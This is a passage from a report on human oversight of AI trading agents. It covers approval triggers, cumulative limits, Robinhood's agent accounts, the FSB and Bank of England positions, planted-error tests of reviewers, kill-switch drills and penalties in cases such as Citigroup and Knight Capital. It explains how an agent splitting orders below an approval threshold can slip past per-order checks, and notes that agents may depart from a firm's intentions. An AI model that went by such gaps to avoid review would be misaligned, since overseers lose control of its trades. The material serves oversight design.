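AI trading agents make the question harder because some can revise their own strategies. There is little evidence on how well people supervise such agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight as conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Outside finance, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which agents that use computers performed better with a person involved than on their own. These studies offer only an analogy to trading, because a person can usually see whether an agent has filled in a form correctly but cannot tell from one profitable trade whether the decision was sound.

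Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, give a rare account of one operator supervising a trading agent. The agent traded simulated money at live market prices. Each night it reviewed its results and could propose changes to its own strategies. For the first two and a half weeks, every change from these reviews needed the operator's approval. For the next five weeks, the changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in the code.

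The operator approved four of the first six proposals and vetoed two, after a median wait of 8.8 hours. Both vetoed proposals were to buy chipmakers' shares closer to the market price after a rally. The code had found nothing wrong with them, but the operator believed that the industry was cyclical and that prices would come back down. Zhang and Li do not report the account's returns, so there is no way to tell whether the vetoes improved them.

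After the changes became automatic, the agent made 56 of them and the checks rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules the agent had added, typically after about eight days. Removing the approval step therefore delayed much of the human review until after the rules had taken effect. A removal does not show that a rule was bad, and the operator, who was also the study's first author, may not have judged the rules impartially.

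An agent can follow its rules closely and still lose money. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents built by their own company, Hygentra. Most of the 2,627 trades were simulated. Each trade had a stop, a price at which the agent would close the position to limit its loss, and 97.5% of all losses fell within these limits. Yet the busiest agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Anyone who shut it down would have been rejecting its strategy rather than fixing a fault. From 13 to 25 August, however, a configuration setting disabled the system that carried out the stops. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason to intervene, even with no opinion on where prices were going.

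The *AllPath* operator helped find faults of this kind. Of six problems in live operation, the operator found three, and the code caught or contained the other three. In one case, four strategies had gone unmonitored for days because the system still treated them as drafts. Their stops were inactive, but every screen displayed them as normal. In another, the system recorded orders that the broker had never accepted, which the operator discovered by reading the trading journal.

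In a nightly review, the agent also found a serious fault in a strategy that was supposed to stop buying a share once it reached 12% of the portfolio. The limit was written as 12, but the system measured proportions as decimals, so it treated the limit as 1,200% and would never have stopped buying. The agent proposed a correction, which the operator approved. An operator who rejected the agent's proposals out of general distrust would have left the fault in place.

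## Which trades should go to a person, and how can a firm test the check?

A person can approve every change an AI trading agent proposes if there are only a few a week. If the agent places hundreds of orders a day, reviewing them all would overwhelm the person, so the firm has to decide which trades need approval and leave the rest to automatic limits. Under this arrangement, called selective approval, the human is in the loop for some trades and on the loop, or out of it, for the others.

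### Choosing the trades

The earlier formula for the value of a veto suggests which trades a person should review. Suppose 1 trade in 1,000 is bad, and a bad trade loses 5% of its value. (Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake, and Knight Capital about 7% of its unwanted positions.) The reviewer catches 60% of bad trades but also stops 1% of good ones, which would have earned 0.1% of their value. Each review costs $40. On average, a review saves 0.003% of the trade's value and gives up 0.001% in missed profits. The remaining 0.002% covers the $40 only if the trade is worth at least $2 million.

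Size is therefore a sensible first criterion, but the right threshold depends on the kind of trade. If 1 in 100 of an agent's first-time purchases is bad, the threshold for those trades falls to about $140,000. If the fund could undo a mistake for 0.5% of the trade's value, requiring approval would lose money at any trade size, because the missed profits would exceed the savings. This assumes that someone notices the mistake while it is still cheap to undo.

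The triggers below are examples. The mandate is the set of instructions and limits that the fund's managers or investors have agreed.

| Criterion | Example of a trigger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Order above $2 million, or above 5% of the share's usual daily volume | Several smaller orders can add up to the same thing |
| Reversibility | Undoing the trade would take over a day or cost more than 0.5% | A trade that is easy to undo on a calm day may not be in a crisis |
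| Novelty | First trade in an instrument, or five times the agent's usual order | A new agent sets it off constantly |
| Market stress | The price has moved 5% in 30 minutes | Many requests arrive at once |
| Distance from the mandate | Purchase takes a holding above 8% of the fund, when the limit is 10% | The written mandate may leave out something investors care about |

Market stress is the hardest condition to handle, because mistakes become more likely and more expensive just when the reviewer's queue is longest. A firm can shorten the queue by tightening the agent's limits in a crisis and letting it trade without approval only to reduce its positions. The system should block any trade outside the mandate outright, since the reviewer has no authority to approve it.

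A program separate from the agent should apply these triggers, using its own data. In the *AllPath* experiment, a unit error turned the agent's limit of 12% of the portfolio into 1,200%. An approval trigger with the same error would never have gone off.

### How small trades add up

Suppose a $50 million fund requires approval for any order above $100,000. Its agent decides that a chipmaker's shares are cheap and buys $95,000 of them every ten minutes. In a 6.5-hour day it places 39 orders and buys $3.7 million of shares. After five days the fund holds $18.5 million of the shares, or 37% of its value, and nobody has approved the position because every order was below the limit.

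The agent might split a large purchase without trying to evade anyone. Splitting is normal practice, and an agent that learns from its results might find that orders below $100,000 trade sooner because they don't wait for a person.

A cumulative limit closes this gap by adding the proposed order to the agent's recent purchases and its unfilled orders. Suppose the agent must ask whenever its purchases since the last approval would exceed $1 million. The first ten orders total $950,000 and go through. The 11th would bring the total to $1,045,000, so it waits for a person's approval. If the count restarts after each approval, the reviewer gets three requests a day instead of 39, and the agent cannot add more than $1 million without asking.

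The reviewer has to see the fund's total holding in the company, because the 11th order on its own is a $95,000 purchase that looks as harmless as the ten before it. Even then, a reviewer could approve three reasonable purchases a day and end the week with 37% of the fund in that company. A hard limit of 10% of the fund would stop the purchases on the second day.

The same problem appears wherever a limit covers too little:

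- A limit on each company misses a bet on an industry. An agent that buys $95,000 of shares in each of 40 chipmakers has put $3.8 million into chips.
- A limit on each agent misses what several agents do together. Five agents that each buy $900,000 of the same share have bought $4.5 million.
- A daily limit starts again every morning. At $1 million a day, an agent can buy $20 million in 20 trading days.
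- A limit on the final position misses pointless trading. If the agent buys and sells $95,000 of shares 39 times in a day, it ends with nothing but has traded $7.4 million. At a cost of 0.05% per trade, it has wasted about $3,700.

A firm therefore needs limits on total positions and on turnover, across all its agents.

### Who uses AI trading agents, and who approves their trades?

Professional firms seem cautious so far. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours, but that its chief analytics officer thought longer-running ones were not yet ready because of security concerns.

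Ordinary investors have adopted trading agents faster. On 27 May 2026, the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a separate account in which it can trade. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, a technology news site, and over 150,000 by late September, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Robinhood then offered all of its roughly 29 million customers agents inside its own app, which need no technical skill to set up. The comparison site Finder later counted about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading, or about $8,000 per customer.

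Many of these customers are experimenting. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some used the accounts mainly for research, and that others set agents against each other or compared an agent's results with their own. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day in late September. Most of these transactions were very unlikely to be trades, since dividing the $1.6 billion total by a single day's transactions gives only about $53 each. The figure probably includes requests for prices and account data.

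Whether a trade on Robinhood needs the customer's approval depends on the kind of agent the customer uses. For agents in the app, approvals are on by default, according to Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work*. The customer can turn them off and let the agent act alone, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). For outside agents, Finder notes that Robinhood's approval setting has not yet reached all customers. Customers without it can tell the agent to ask first, but that safeguard depends on the agent following the instruction.

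The June 2026 version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. It does not require the agent to run the simulation first. An approval step in the broker's own system is a stronger check because the agent cannot skip it by misunderstanding the customer.

With approvals off, the customer may be the only person who looks at the trades. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that customers assume all risk for their orders. Its support page, *Agentic Trading overview*, makes customers responsible for checking that the agent works as they intended, even though Robinhood warns there that the agent's strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

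A broker that sends the order to an exchange must still apply the limits in the American market access rule, and Roberts notes that customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. But these limits would not stop a $200 purchase of the wrong company's shares. The most useful protection is probably the separate account, because it limits total losses. If the customer puts in $2,000 and the account cannot borrow, the customer can lose at most $2,000, even through a long series of small mistakes.

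Customers also get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. But a notification that arrives after a trade cannot prevent it, and disconnecting may leave earlier orders in place. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. Under those terms, turning approvals on or disabling the agent prevented new instructions but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. The customer terms may differ, but if they work the same way, a customer who wants to stop everything has to disconnect the agent and then cancel its waiting orders.

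Other brokers, including eToro, Coinbase and Webull, let customers connect agents. FINRA has warned that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and it wants brokers to work out where human oversight is needed, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In June, a group of House Democrats wrote to the SEC chair to ask how the agency oversees this kind of trading.

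### What regulators recommended in 2026

In her speech at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal on 30 June, Breeden argued that regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents, and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She said rules on governance and accountability might have to become more sophisticated. Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift, since the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

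Her remark covered agents that shop and make payments as well as those that trade, and she did not say that people should stop approving large trades. The numbers above support her on small trades. A person can approve every order if an agent places 39 a day, but not if it places 39 a minute.

Breeden also discussed switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents make them act as a herd.

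A market-wide switch addresses a danger that no firm's reviewer can see. Suppose 10,000 agents react to the same news by each selling $50,000 of a share. A careful person might approve any one of these small sales, but together they come to $500 million. This is the cumulative problem spread over many firms. But a market-wide halt also traps people trying to cut their losses. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be more precise, though exchanges would need to know which orders the agents placed.

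Another possibility is to cut agents off from the financial system. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing access to payment networks could serve as a de facto kill switch. The nearest equivalent for a trading agent is for its broker to close the connection. That would stop new trades, but someone would still have to manage the agent's open positions.

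The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, gave more practical advice. In its June draft, it recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB also warned that AI agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff knew or could intervene.

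The final guidance of 15 October went further. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, how autonomous and complex the system is, and how well people can explain its output.

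The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approval because a manager who trusts an experienced trader with $1 million relies on the trader's common sense for anything the instructions don't cover. An agent with an equally good record might still do something no trader would consider.

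An agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to passages quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm should therefore review its triggers after each such change, even if the agent has worked well for months.

The guidance is not binding and leaves the thresholds to firms. It is for FSB members' financial institutions, so it does not cover the Robinhood customer who turns approvals off. A broker could apply the same idea by letting customers turn off approval only for trades below a certain size, with a cumulative limit on those trades.

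### The case for approving every consequential trade

Triggers can catch only the kinds of trouble that somebody anticipated. The earlier $5 million sale of the wrong company's shares, for example, passed every limit. If agents can misread their goals in unexpected ways, such mistakes should become more common, which strengthens the argument for having a person look at every trade that matters.

Breeden doubted that people could approve all agent actions, and the FSB wants approval for the risky ones. Someone who wants approval for every consequential trade mainly disagrees with them about which rule to start with. A firm can let an agent trade freely unless a trigger sends the trade to a person, or it can require approval until it has evidence that a type of trade is safe.

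The second approach is expensive if it never ends. Suppose an agent places 2,000 orders a day and a reviewer can handle 60 an hour. Reviewing every order takes six reviewers and, at $40 a review, costs $80,000 a day. If triggers pick out 100 trades, one reviewer can handle them for $4,000. Checking the other 1,900 smaller trades costs the remaining $76,000. If each of these is worth at most $100,000 and a bad one loses 5%, catching one saves at most $5,000. With a reviewer who catches 60% of bad trades, checking the smaller trades pays for itself only if at least 1 in 75 of them is bad.

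A mature program should do far better than that, but nobody knows whether a new agent will, which is a good reason to approve every trade at first. If the agent then makes 225 trades in a row without a fault, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 75 are faulty, provided that someone checked those trades thoroughly and future trades resemble them. The firm can then stop approving the smaller trades. After a major update to the agent, the count should start again.

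Even then, the firm should send a random sample of the smaller trades to a person. At 20 of the 1,900 a day, the reviewer will have checked 300 after three weeks. A fault among them would show that the triggers miss some trades that a person should see.

### Planting errors in the queue

An approval log shows which trades a reviewer refused, but not how many bad trades they approved. To measure this, a firm can add faulty orders to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. The firm needs a separate hard block behind the reviewer, so that a planted order cannot reach the market if the reviewer approves it.

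The errors should resemble real ones: an extra zero, a purchase entered as a sale, the wrong company, an old price, a repeat of an earlier order, or the last of many small trades that together exceed the mandate. The firm should also include correct orders that look unusual. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing every unusual order, and the missed profits would not show up in the test.

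A reviewer who catches all 100 planted errors in a test could still miss some real ones. If their true miss rate were 3%, they would have about a 4.8% chance of a perfect score (0.97^100). At 2%, the chance would be about 13%. The test is therefore good evidence against a miss rate above 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but a rate of 2% remains quite possible. When a reviewer misses nothing, dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible miss rate.

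| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Time needed at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | 20 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 60 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | More than 11 years |

If a mistake could cost $48 million, as Citigroup's did, a 3% chance that the reviewer misses it is an expected loss of about $1.4 million. A firm with that much at stake cannot rely on a reviewer alone, even one who missed nothing in a test, and also needs a hard block.

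The calculation also assumes that the tests are alike. If the 100 errors include 20 of each of five types, the firm can rule out only a miss rate above 14% for any one type. The same limit applies to each reviewer if five reviewers caught 20 errors each. A test on quiet mornings reveals little about how a reviewer would do in a crash.

Planting more errors gives faster results but makes the test less realistic, because a reviewer who sees one bad order a day will be more alert than one who sees one a year. The added alertness may be a benefit while the tests continue, but the firm should not assume that the reviewer would do as well without them.

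### Drills, records and reading times

A kill switch drill tests whether people can stop trading that has already begun. The firm can run a faulty algorithm in a copy of its trading system, without warning the staff, and time how long they take to notice the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and stop the algorithm. Some drills should take place when the usual person is away, since the Citigroup desk that missed the alerts was covering for another desk. Afterwards, the firm should check that no orders are still open, that the program is not sending new ones, and that someone knows what positions remain. For an AI agent, it should also check that the agent cannot reconnect by itself.

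Firms run too few drills to measure the failure rate precisely. Even if staff stop the program within a minute in all 12 monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be 22%. Drills are mainly useful for finding particular faults, such as an expired password or a manager nobody can reach.

The firm should also record what each veto saved or cost. Suppose a reviewer refuses a $500,000 purchase and the firm compares prices after five days. If the share has fallen 4%, the veto saved $20,000. If it has risen 2%, the veto cost $10,000. The firm has to fix the comparison date in advance, or someone can choose the date that makes the veto look best. The estimate is less reliable for a very large order, because the purchase itself would have moved the price.

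A firm needs a long time to tell from records of this kind whether a reviewer has good investment judgement. If the result of a veto typically varies by $10,000 either way and the true average saving is $500, the firm needs about 1,600 vetoes to distinguish the saving from luck. Vetoes of malfunctions belong in a separate list, because one prevented disaster could hide the losses from hundreds of poor investment decisions.

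The quickest warning sign is how long the reviewer takes to click after the order appears. A screen with 120 words takes about 30 seconds to read, so a reviewer who usually approves in three seconds is not reading all of it. They may know which two figures to look at, so the firm should compare these times with the results for planted errors before drawing a conclusion. A long review time is weak evidence of care, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

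Brokers could collect similar figures for retail customers, who have no one else to test them. If customers approve nearly every trade within two seconds, default approvals protect them less than they appear to.

Test results should also change which trades go to the reviewer. In the example at the start of this section, a reviewer who caught 60% of bad trades was worth the cost on trades above $2 million. If a test with planted errors shows that the reviewer catches only 30%, the threshold rises to $8 million, and the firm must either improve the review or find an automatic limit for trades between $2 million and $8 million.

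## Who answers to the regulator when the human check fails?

When a person approves a bad trade, or is too slow to stop a faulty algorithm, the regulator usually penalises the firm. The firm's managers, risk and compliance staff and traders have duties too. Some of these duties are only to the employer, and a regulator needs a separate legal basis to act against the individual. The main duties are:

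| Who | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Comply with RTS 6 for all its algorithms, including bought ones | The same, since Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU | Keep controls that prevent erroneous orders, and review them regularly |
| Senior managers | Approve the yearly self-assessment | Also take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Chief executive certifies the controls each year |
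| Risk and compliance staff | Monitor trading, lead the self-assessment, understand and challenge the algorithms | The same, and some need a yearly certificate of fitness | Carry out the firm's supervisory procedures |
| Trader in charge | Monitor the algorithm and respond to problems | Also act with due skill, care and diligence | Usually register with FINRA and pass an exam |
| Software supplier | Mainly what the contract requires | The same | The same |

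### Lines of accountability in the EU

RTS 6 requires a firm to have clear lines of accountability and good internal communication, and to separate its trading desks from the staff who support them. For the algorithm that bought the carmaker's shares in the earlier example, the firm should be able to name the person who authorised its use, the trader in charge and whoever monitors it independently.

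According to ESMA, the risk management function has primary responsibility for the yearly self-assessment, internal auditors, if the firm has any, review it, and senior management approves it. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of the algorithms but must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. If an algorithm uses AI, the firm must be able to explain how the AI affects its decisions.

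Gradual changes can make it unclear who is responsible. A firm must approve and record every material change to an algorithm, but ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a model's typical order grows by 3% a week. Each weekly increase looks minor, but after a year the orders are more than four and a half times as large, and nobody has approved an increase of that size.

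RTS 6 places its duties on the firm, so a trader who ignores an alert may put the firm in breach. MiFID II also requires EU countries to allow penalties on members of a firm's management body, and on anyone else responsible under national law for a breach. Whether that includes the trader depends on the country.

### Outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, in ESMA's words. Its contract can require the supplier to test the software, keep records, or meet technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself. But if the supplier fails to do so, the regulator will still hold the firm responsible.

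The same principle applies when a firm outsources risk management. ESMA expects someone inside the firm to help set the trading limits, even if another company in the same group does the rest of the work. When one firm generates an order and another executes it, the executing firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6, and both are responsible if both engage in algorithmic trading. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must ensure that those clients comply, even when a client is a regulated firm.

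Germany's financial regulator applied this principle after Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022. Citigroup's Frankfurt subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring and administration of its computer trading to London, where the error occurred, according to Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error*. The regulator still held the subsidiary responsible for the design of the trading system and fined it €12,975,000 (BaFin (2024)).

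The supplier has far fewer duties to financial regulators. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act puts technology companies that are critical to the financial system under direct oversight, but an ordinary supplier of trading software answers mainly to its customers. In the United States, a broker may use another company's technology for its market access controls, but it must keep control of them and remains responsible if they fail.

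A firm can be responsible for software it barely understands. The FCA found in its 2025 review that some firms using outside algorithms had a poor technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them and relied on the supplier's own simulation tests. In *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, one practitioner explained that the firm's US parent group made all decisions about new technology and suppliers. The British firm would have to answer to the FCA for systems it had not chosen.

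### The AI Act's oversight duty does not cover trading

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed human oversight duties only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

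ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list is subject to annual review, so trading could be added later. For now, a trading system that counts as AI may have to meet the Act's transparency rules if it deals directly with people, as a chatbot that takes a customer's instructions would.

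A firm's human oversight duties therefore come from RTS 6. RTS 6 already requires trained staff, live monitoring and a kill switch, so applying the AI Act would add little to the person's power to stop trading. It would do more to support the person's judgement, because RTS 6 has no specific requirement to guard against automation bias. It would also legally require the developer to make oversight possible, whereas under RTS 6 an outside supplier's obligations depend on its contract with the firm.

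### Senior managers and "reasonable steps" in the UK

Britain has the most developed system for holding individuals in financial firms to account. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator must approve the most senior people before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The firm itself must certify every year that people in certain less senior jobs are fit to do them.

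These jobs include approving the use of a trading algorithm or a change to one, and having significant responsibility for managing checks that algorithms comply with the rules. Approving individual orders does not by itself require a certificate, although other parts of the person's job may. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirements from legislation so that the regulators could replace them with something lighter.

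A senior manager can face a penalty if the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove all of this, not only that something went wrong.

Suppose an internal audit warns the manager of a trading business that nobody checks why traders override soft blocks. The manager assigns someone to fix this, pays for the work and asks for proof that it is finished. If a trader then overrides a soft block by mistake, the manager has a good defence. That defence would be much weaker if the manager had filed the report and done nothing. The manager can delegate the work, but has to choose a suitable person and follow up.

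The Prudential Regulation Authority used this test in a case about outsourcing. In 2023, it fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. He had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready. A manager who relies on a supplier's trading algorithm could face the same test, although this case did not involve trading.

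More junior staff, including traders, must follow the FCA's conduct rules, which require due skill, care and diligence. The FCA considers them in breach only if they are personally culpable, meaning that they acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard. A typing error alone might not meet that test, but dismissing hundreds of warnings unread might, depending on how often the trader had seen harmless warnings and what the firm had taught its traders to do.

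### Certification and registration in the United States

The American market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the broker's controls and supervisory procedures each year, and to confirm that the broker has reviewed both. This makes it harder for the chief executive to claim that somebody else was responsible for the controls, but it does not create personal liability for every mistaken order.

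The SEC found Knight Capital's 2012 certificate defective because it stated only that the firm had processes to comply, while the rule required the chief executive to certify that the controls complied. The SEC counted this among the firm's violations and did not charge the chief executive.

Since January 2017, FINRA has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as a securities trader. Anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day must also register. Both groups must pass an exam that covers trading rules, but not every programmer on the team has to register.

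Britain had no equivalent exam for wholesale traders or their monitors when *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* was written. One compliance professional interviewed for the paper wanted exams on algorithmic trading and how to monitor it. A developer could learn to recognize market manipulation by studying for such an exam, but Goldman's employee could not have learned from one that the bank had changed its software the day before.

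Registration and certification also do not replace ordinary supervision. The SEC can penalise a supervisor for failing to reasonably supervise someone who breaks the securities laws. As in Britain, supervisors have a defence if they followed sound procedures and had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Who paid in the four cases?

| Company | Regulator and penalty | Main ground | Company's loss |
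|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, London | FCA, £27.8 million | Missing hard block, poorly designed warnings, inadequate monitoring | $48 million |
| Citigroup, London | Prudential Regulation Authority, £33.9 million | Weak trading controls over four years, despite repeated warnings | Same incident |
| Citigroup, Frankfurt | BaFin, €13.0 million | No effective limits or controls against erroneous orders | Same incident |
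| London Metal Exchange | FCA, £9.2 million | Inadequate controls and policies for severe market stress | None reported |
| Knight Capital | SEC, $12 million | Inadequate controls under the market access rule | More than $460 million |
| Goldman Sachs | SEC, $7 million | Inadequate controls under the market access rule | $38 million |

At the exchange rates Zawya used, Citigroup's three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice what it had lost on the mistaken sale. Goldman's fine was 18% of its loss and Knight's less than 3%. Knight suffered far more from the loss itself than from the SEC's penalty, and it merged with a competitor the year after the loss.

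The size of the FCA's fine for Citigroup depended mainly on how long the firm had lacked a basic control. The FCA began with the £480.8 million of revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when the New York desk got the basket limit that London lacked. It took 15% of that revenue, a rate that reflected the seriousness of the breach. It then cut the result by 45%, after weighing the firm's previous fines against its improvements and the other regulator's penalty, and took off another 30% because the firm settled early.

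The FCA did not directly use the size of the mistaken order in this calculation. If it had counted one average year of revenue instead of nine, the same percentages would have produced a fine of about £3.1 million. Most of the penalty therefore reflects years of decisions, or failures to decide, by people other than the trader.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's case also covered the years before the error. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the order system the trader later used, and warned that erroneous orders might follow. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator, described the case as the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

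Other incidents had exposed weak controls, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Over 14 months, Citigroup traders changed a size limit in a quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. A software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders, and nobody noticed for four months. Then, in May 2021, the firm generated more than a million orders in one share before staff cancelled them. The exchange noticed the problem first, because the bug had also prevented the firm's own alerts.

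To calculate the London Metal Exchange's fine, the FCA started with 10% of £146.8 million in revenue, because it considered the breach less serious than Citigroup's. It criticised the exchange for training and briefing its overnight staff poorly and for failing to publish its policy on one of its two price bands. The FCA said the case was its first enforcement action against a UK investment exchange.

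The exchange was also slow to tell the regulator that its overnight team had suspended the price bands. Senior managers learned of the suspension on about 9 March 2022, and the FCA asked about it directly on 6 April, but the exchange did not disclose it until 19 May. The FCA treated the delay as an aggravating factor, though it did not allege that anyone had withheld the information deliberately.

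### Did any individual face a penalty?

There is no public record of a regulator sanctioning an individual in any of the four cases. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority addressed their Citigroup notices only to the firm. Neither regulator named the trader or explained why it took no action against individuals, so it is unclear whether they investigated anyone and found no personal fault, or never considered doing so.

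The Senior Managers and Certification Regime did not cover investment exchanges in 2022, so the FCA could not apply the reasonable steps test to the London Metal Exchange managers who went off duty without briefing the Hong Kong team. The FCA criticised how the exchange had trained and instructed the team, but did not mention any discipline by the exchange in its published findings.

Employers acted in at least two cases, although the reports give few details. Citigroup placed the trader on leave while it reviewed the incident, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Wealth Advisor. Caproasia's *Citigroup Fat-Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings But Approved the Orders* (2024) reported that the trader had since left the bank but gave no reason, so the trader may have resigned or been dismissed.

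Early reports based on unnamed sources call for some caution. *Citigroup's fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*, carried by American Banker, reported that the trader was working from home and added an extra zero, but the FCA later found that the trader had typed the right number in the wrong box.

Press reports in August 2013 said that Goldman had placed four employees on leave. The SEC brought its case only against the bank and did not name the employee who lifted the blocks. It also took no action against individuals at Knight, and its findings do not show whether Knight disciplined the technician who missed one of the eight servers.

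After it was fined, Citigroup's German unit said the matter "arose from an individual error" (Zawya). The Prudential Regulation Authority agreed that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause, but added that the firm's controls should have stopped the order from reaching the market. Both accounts are accurate, but the reason to fine the firm is the failure of its controls rather than the trader's mistake.

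### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's August 2025 review of ten principal trading firms covers more ordinary firms than enforcement cases do, since those cases come from firms where something went badly wrong. The review drew on the firms' self-assessments, further data and meetings. Most of the firms understood RTS 6 well, and their governance had improved since the previous review in 2018.

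The review also found that some firms had not settled who was responsible for key steps in deploying an algorithm. The FCA reminded firms that their policies must identify the individuals who manage pre-trade and post-trade controls. Other firms went well beyond the minimum by having a senior manager approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

Technical knowledge among compliance staff varied widely. Before an algorithm went live, compliance staff at the best firms questioned its developers about how it would behave in the market. At other firms, they knew too little to challenge the traders or had little involvement in important decisions. Some compliance staff did not properly understand how their firm's trading controls worked.

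Practitioners had described the same problem four years earlier. In *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a senior compliance professional doubted that many people besides the trading desk and the developers knew even in basic terms what each algorithm did. Another feared that compliance staff could only go by what the programmer told them. A compliance officer in that position has the authority to object but doesn't know enough about the algorithm to judge when to use it.

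Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including outsourcing and compliance training, so the firms that most need to improve may be the least likely to report a weakness.

The FCA gave each of the ten firms individual feedback. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that it also required attestations from two of them. An attestation is a formal confirmation that a firm has made or will make particular improvements. As of September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests as part of its follow-up. Ten firms are too few to describe the whole industry, and the FCA did not publish how many had each weakness.

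### Would fining individuals work better?

Critics of fines on firms can argue that the wrong people pay, because shareholders bear the cost while the managers who omitted a control may have left years earlier. The case of Citigroup's London broker offers some support for this view. The FCA fined it £10 million in 2005 over its trading, and in 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined several Citigroup companies, including the broker, £43.9 million for failures of systems and controls. Neither fine led the firm to install the missing hard block in London before 2022.

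A personal fine can also be much smaller than a fine on a firm and still matter. Abarca's £81,620 fine would be trivial to a bank, but few employees could ignore it, and a public finding of misconduct can damage a career. A manager who expects to answer personally for an unfixed audit finding has a harder time putting off the work for another year.

Firms, however, control the conditions their traders work in. Citigroup's trader could not install a hard block, redesign the pop-up or fill the vacancy on the monitoring desk. After an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that traders frequently received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This gave the firm a chance to learn that its traders were getting used to the warning.

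Threatening the trader probably would not have prevented the mistake either. Deterrence works on people who know they are taking a risk, and the trader believed the order was correct. A trader who feared a fine might have scrolled through the warnings, but might also have refused many good orders to stay safe.

The earlier formula for the value of a veto shows how costly this caution could be. In that example, 2% of trades were bad, and a reviewer who caught 60% of them and wrongly stopped 5% of the good ones gained the firm $462 per trade. Suppose the threat of a personal fine makes the reviewer catch 80% of the bad trades but also refuse 25% of the good ones. The gain falls to $270 per trade, even though the reviewer lets through half as many bad trades. A regulator would see only the drop in bad trades, because nobody reports the good trades that the reviewer refused.

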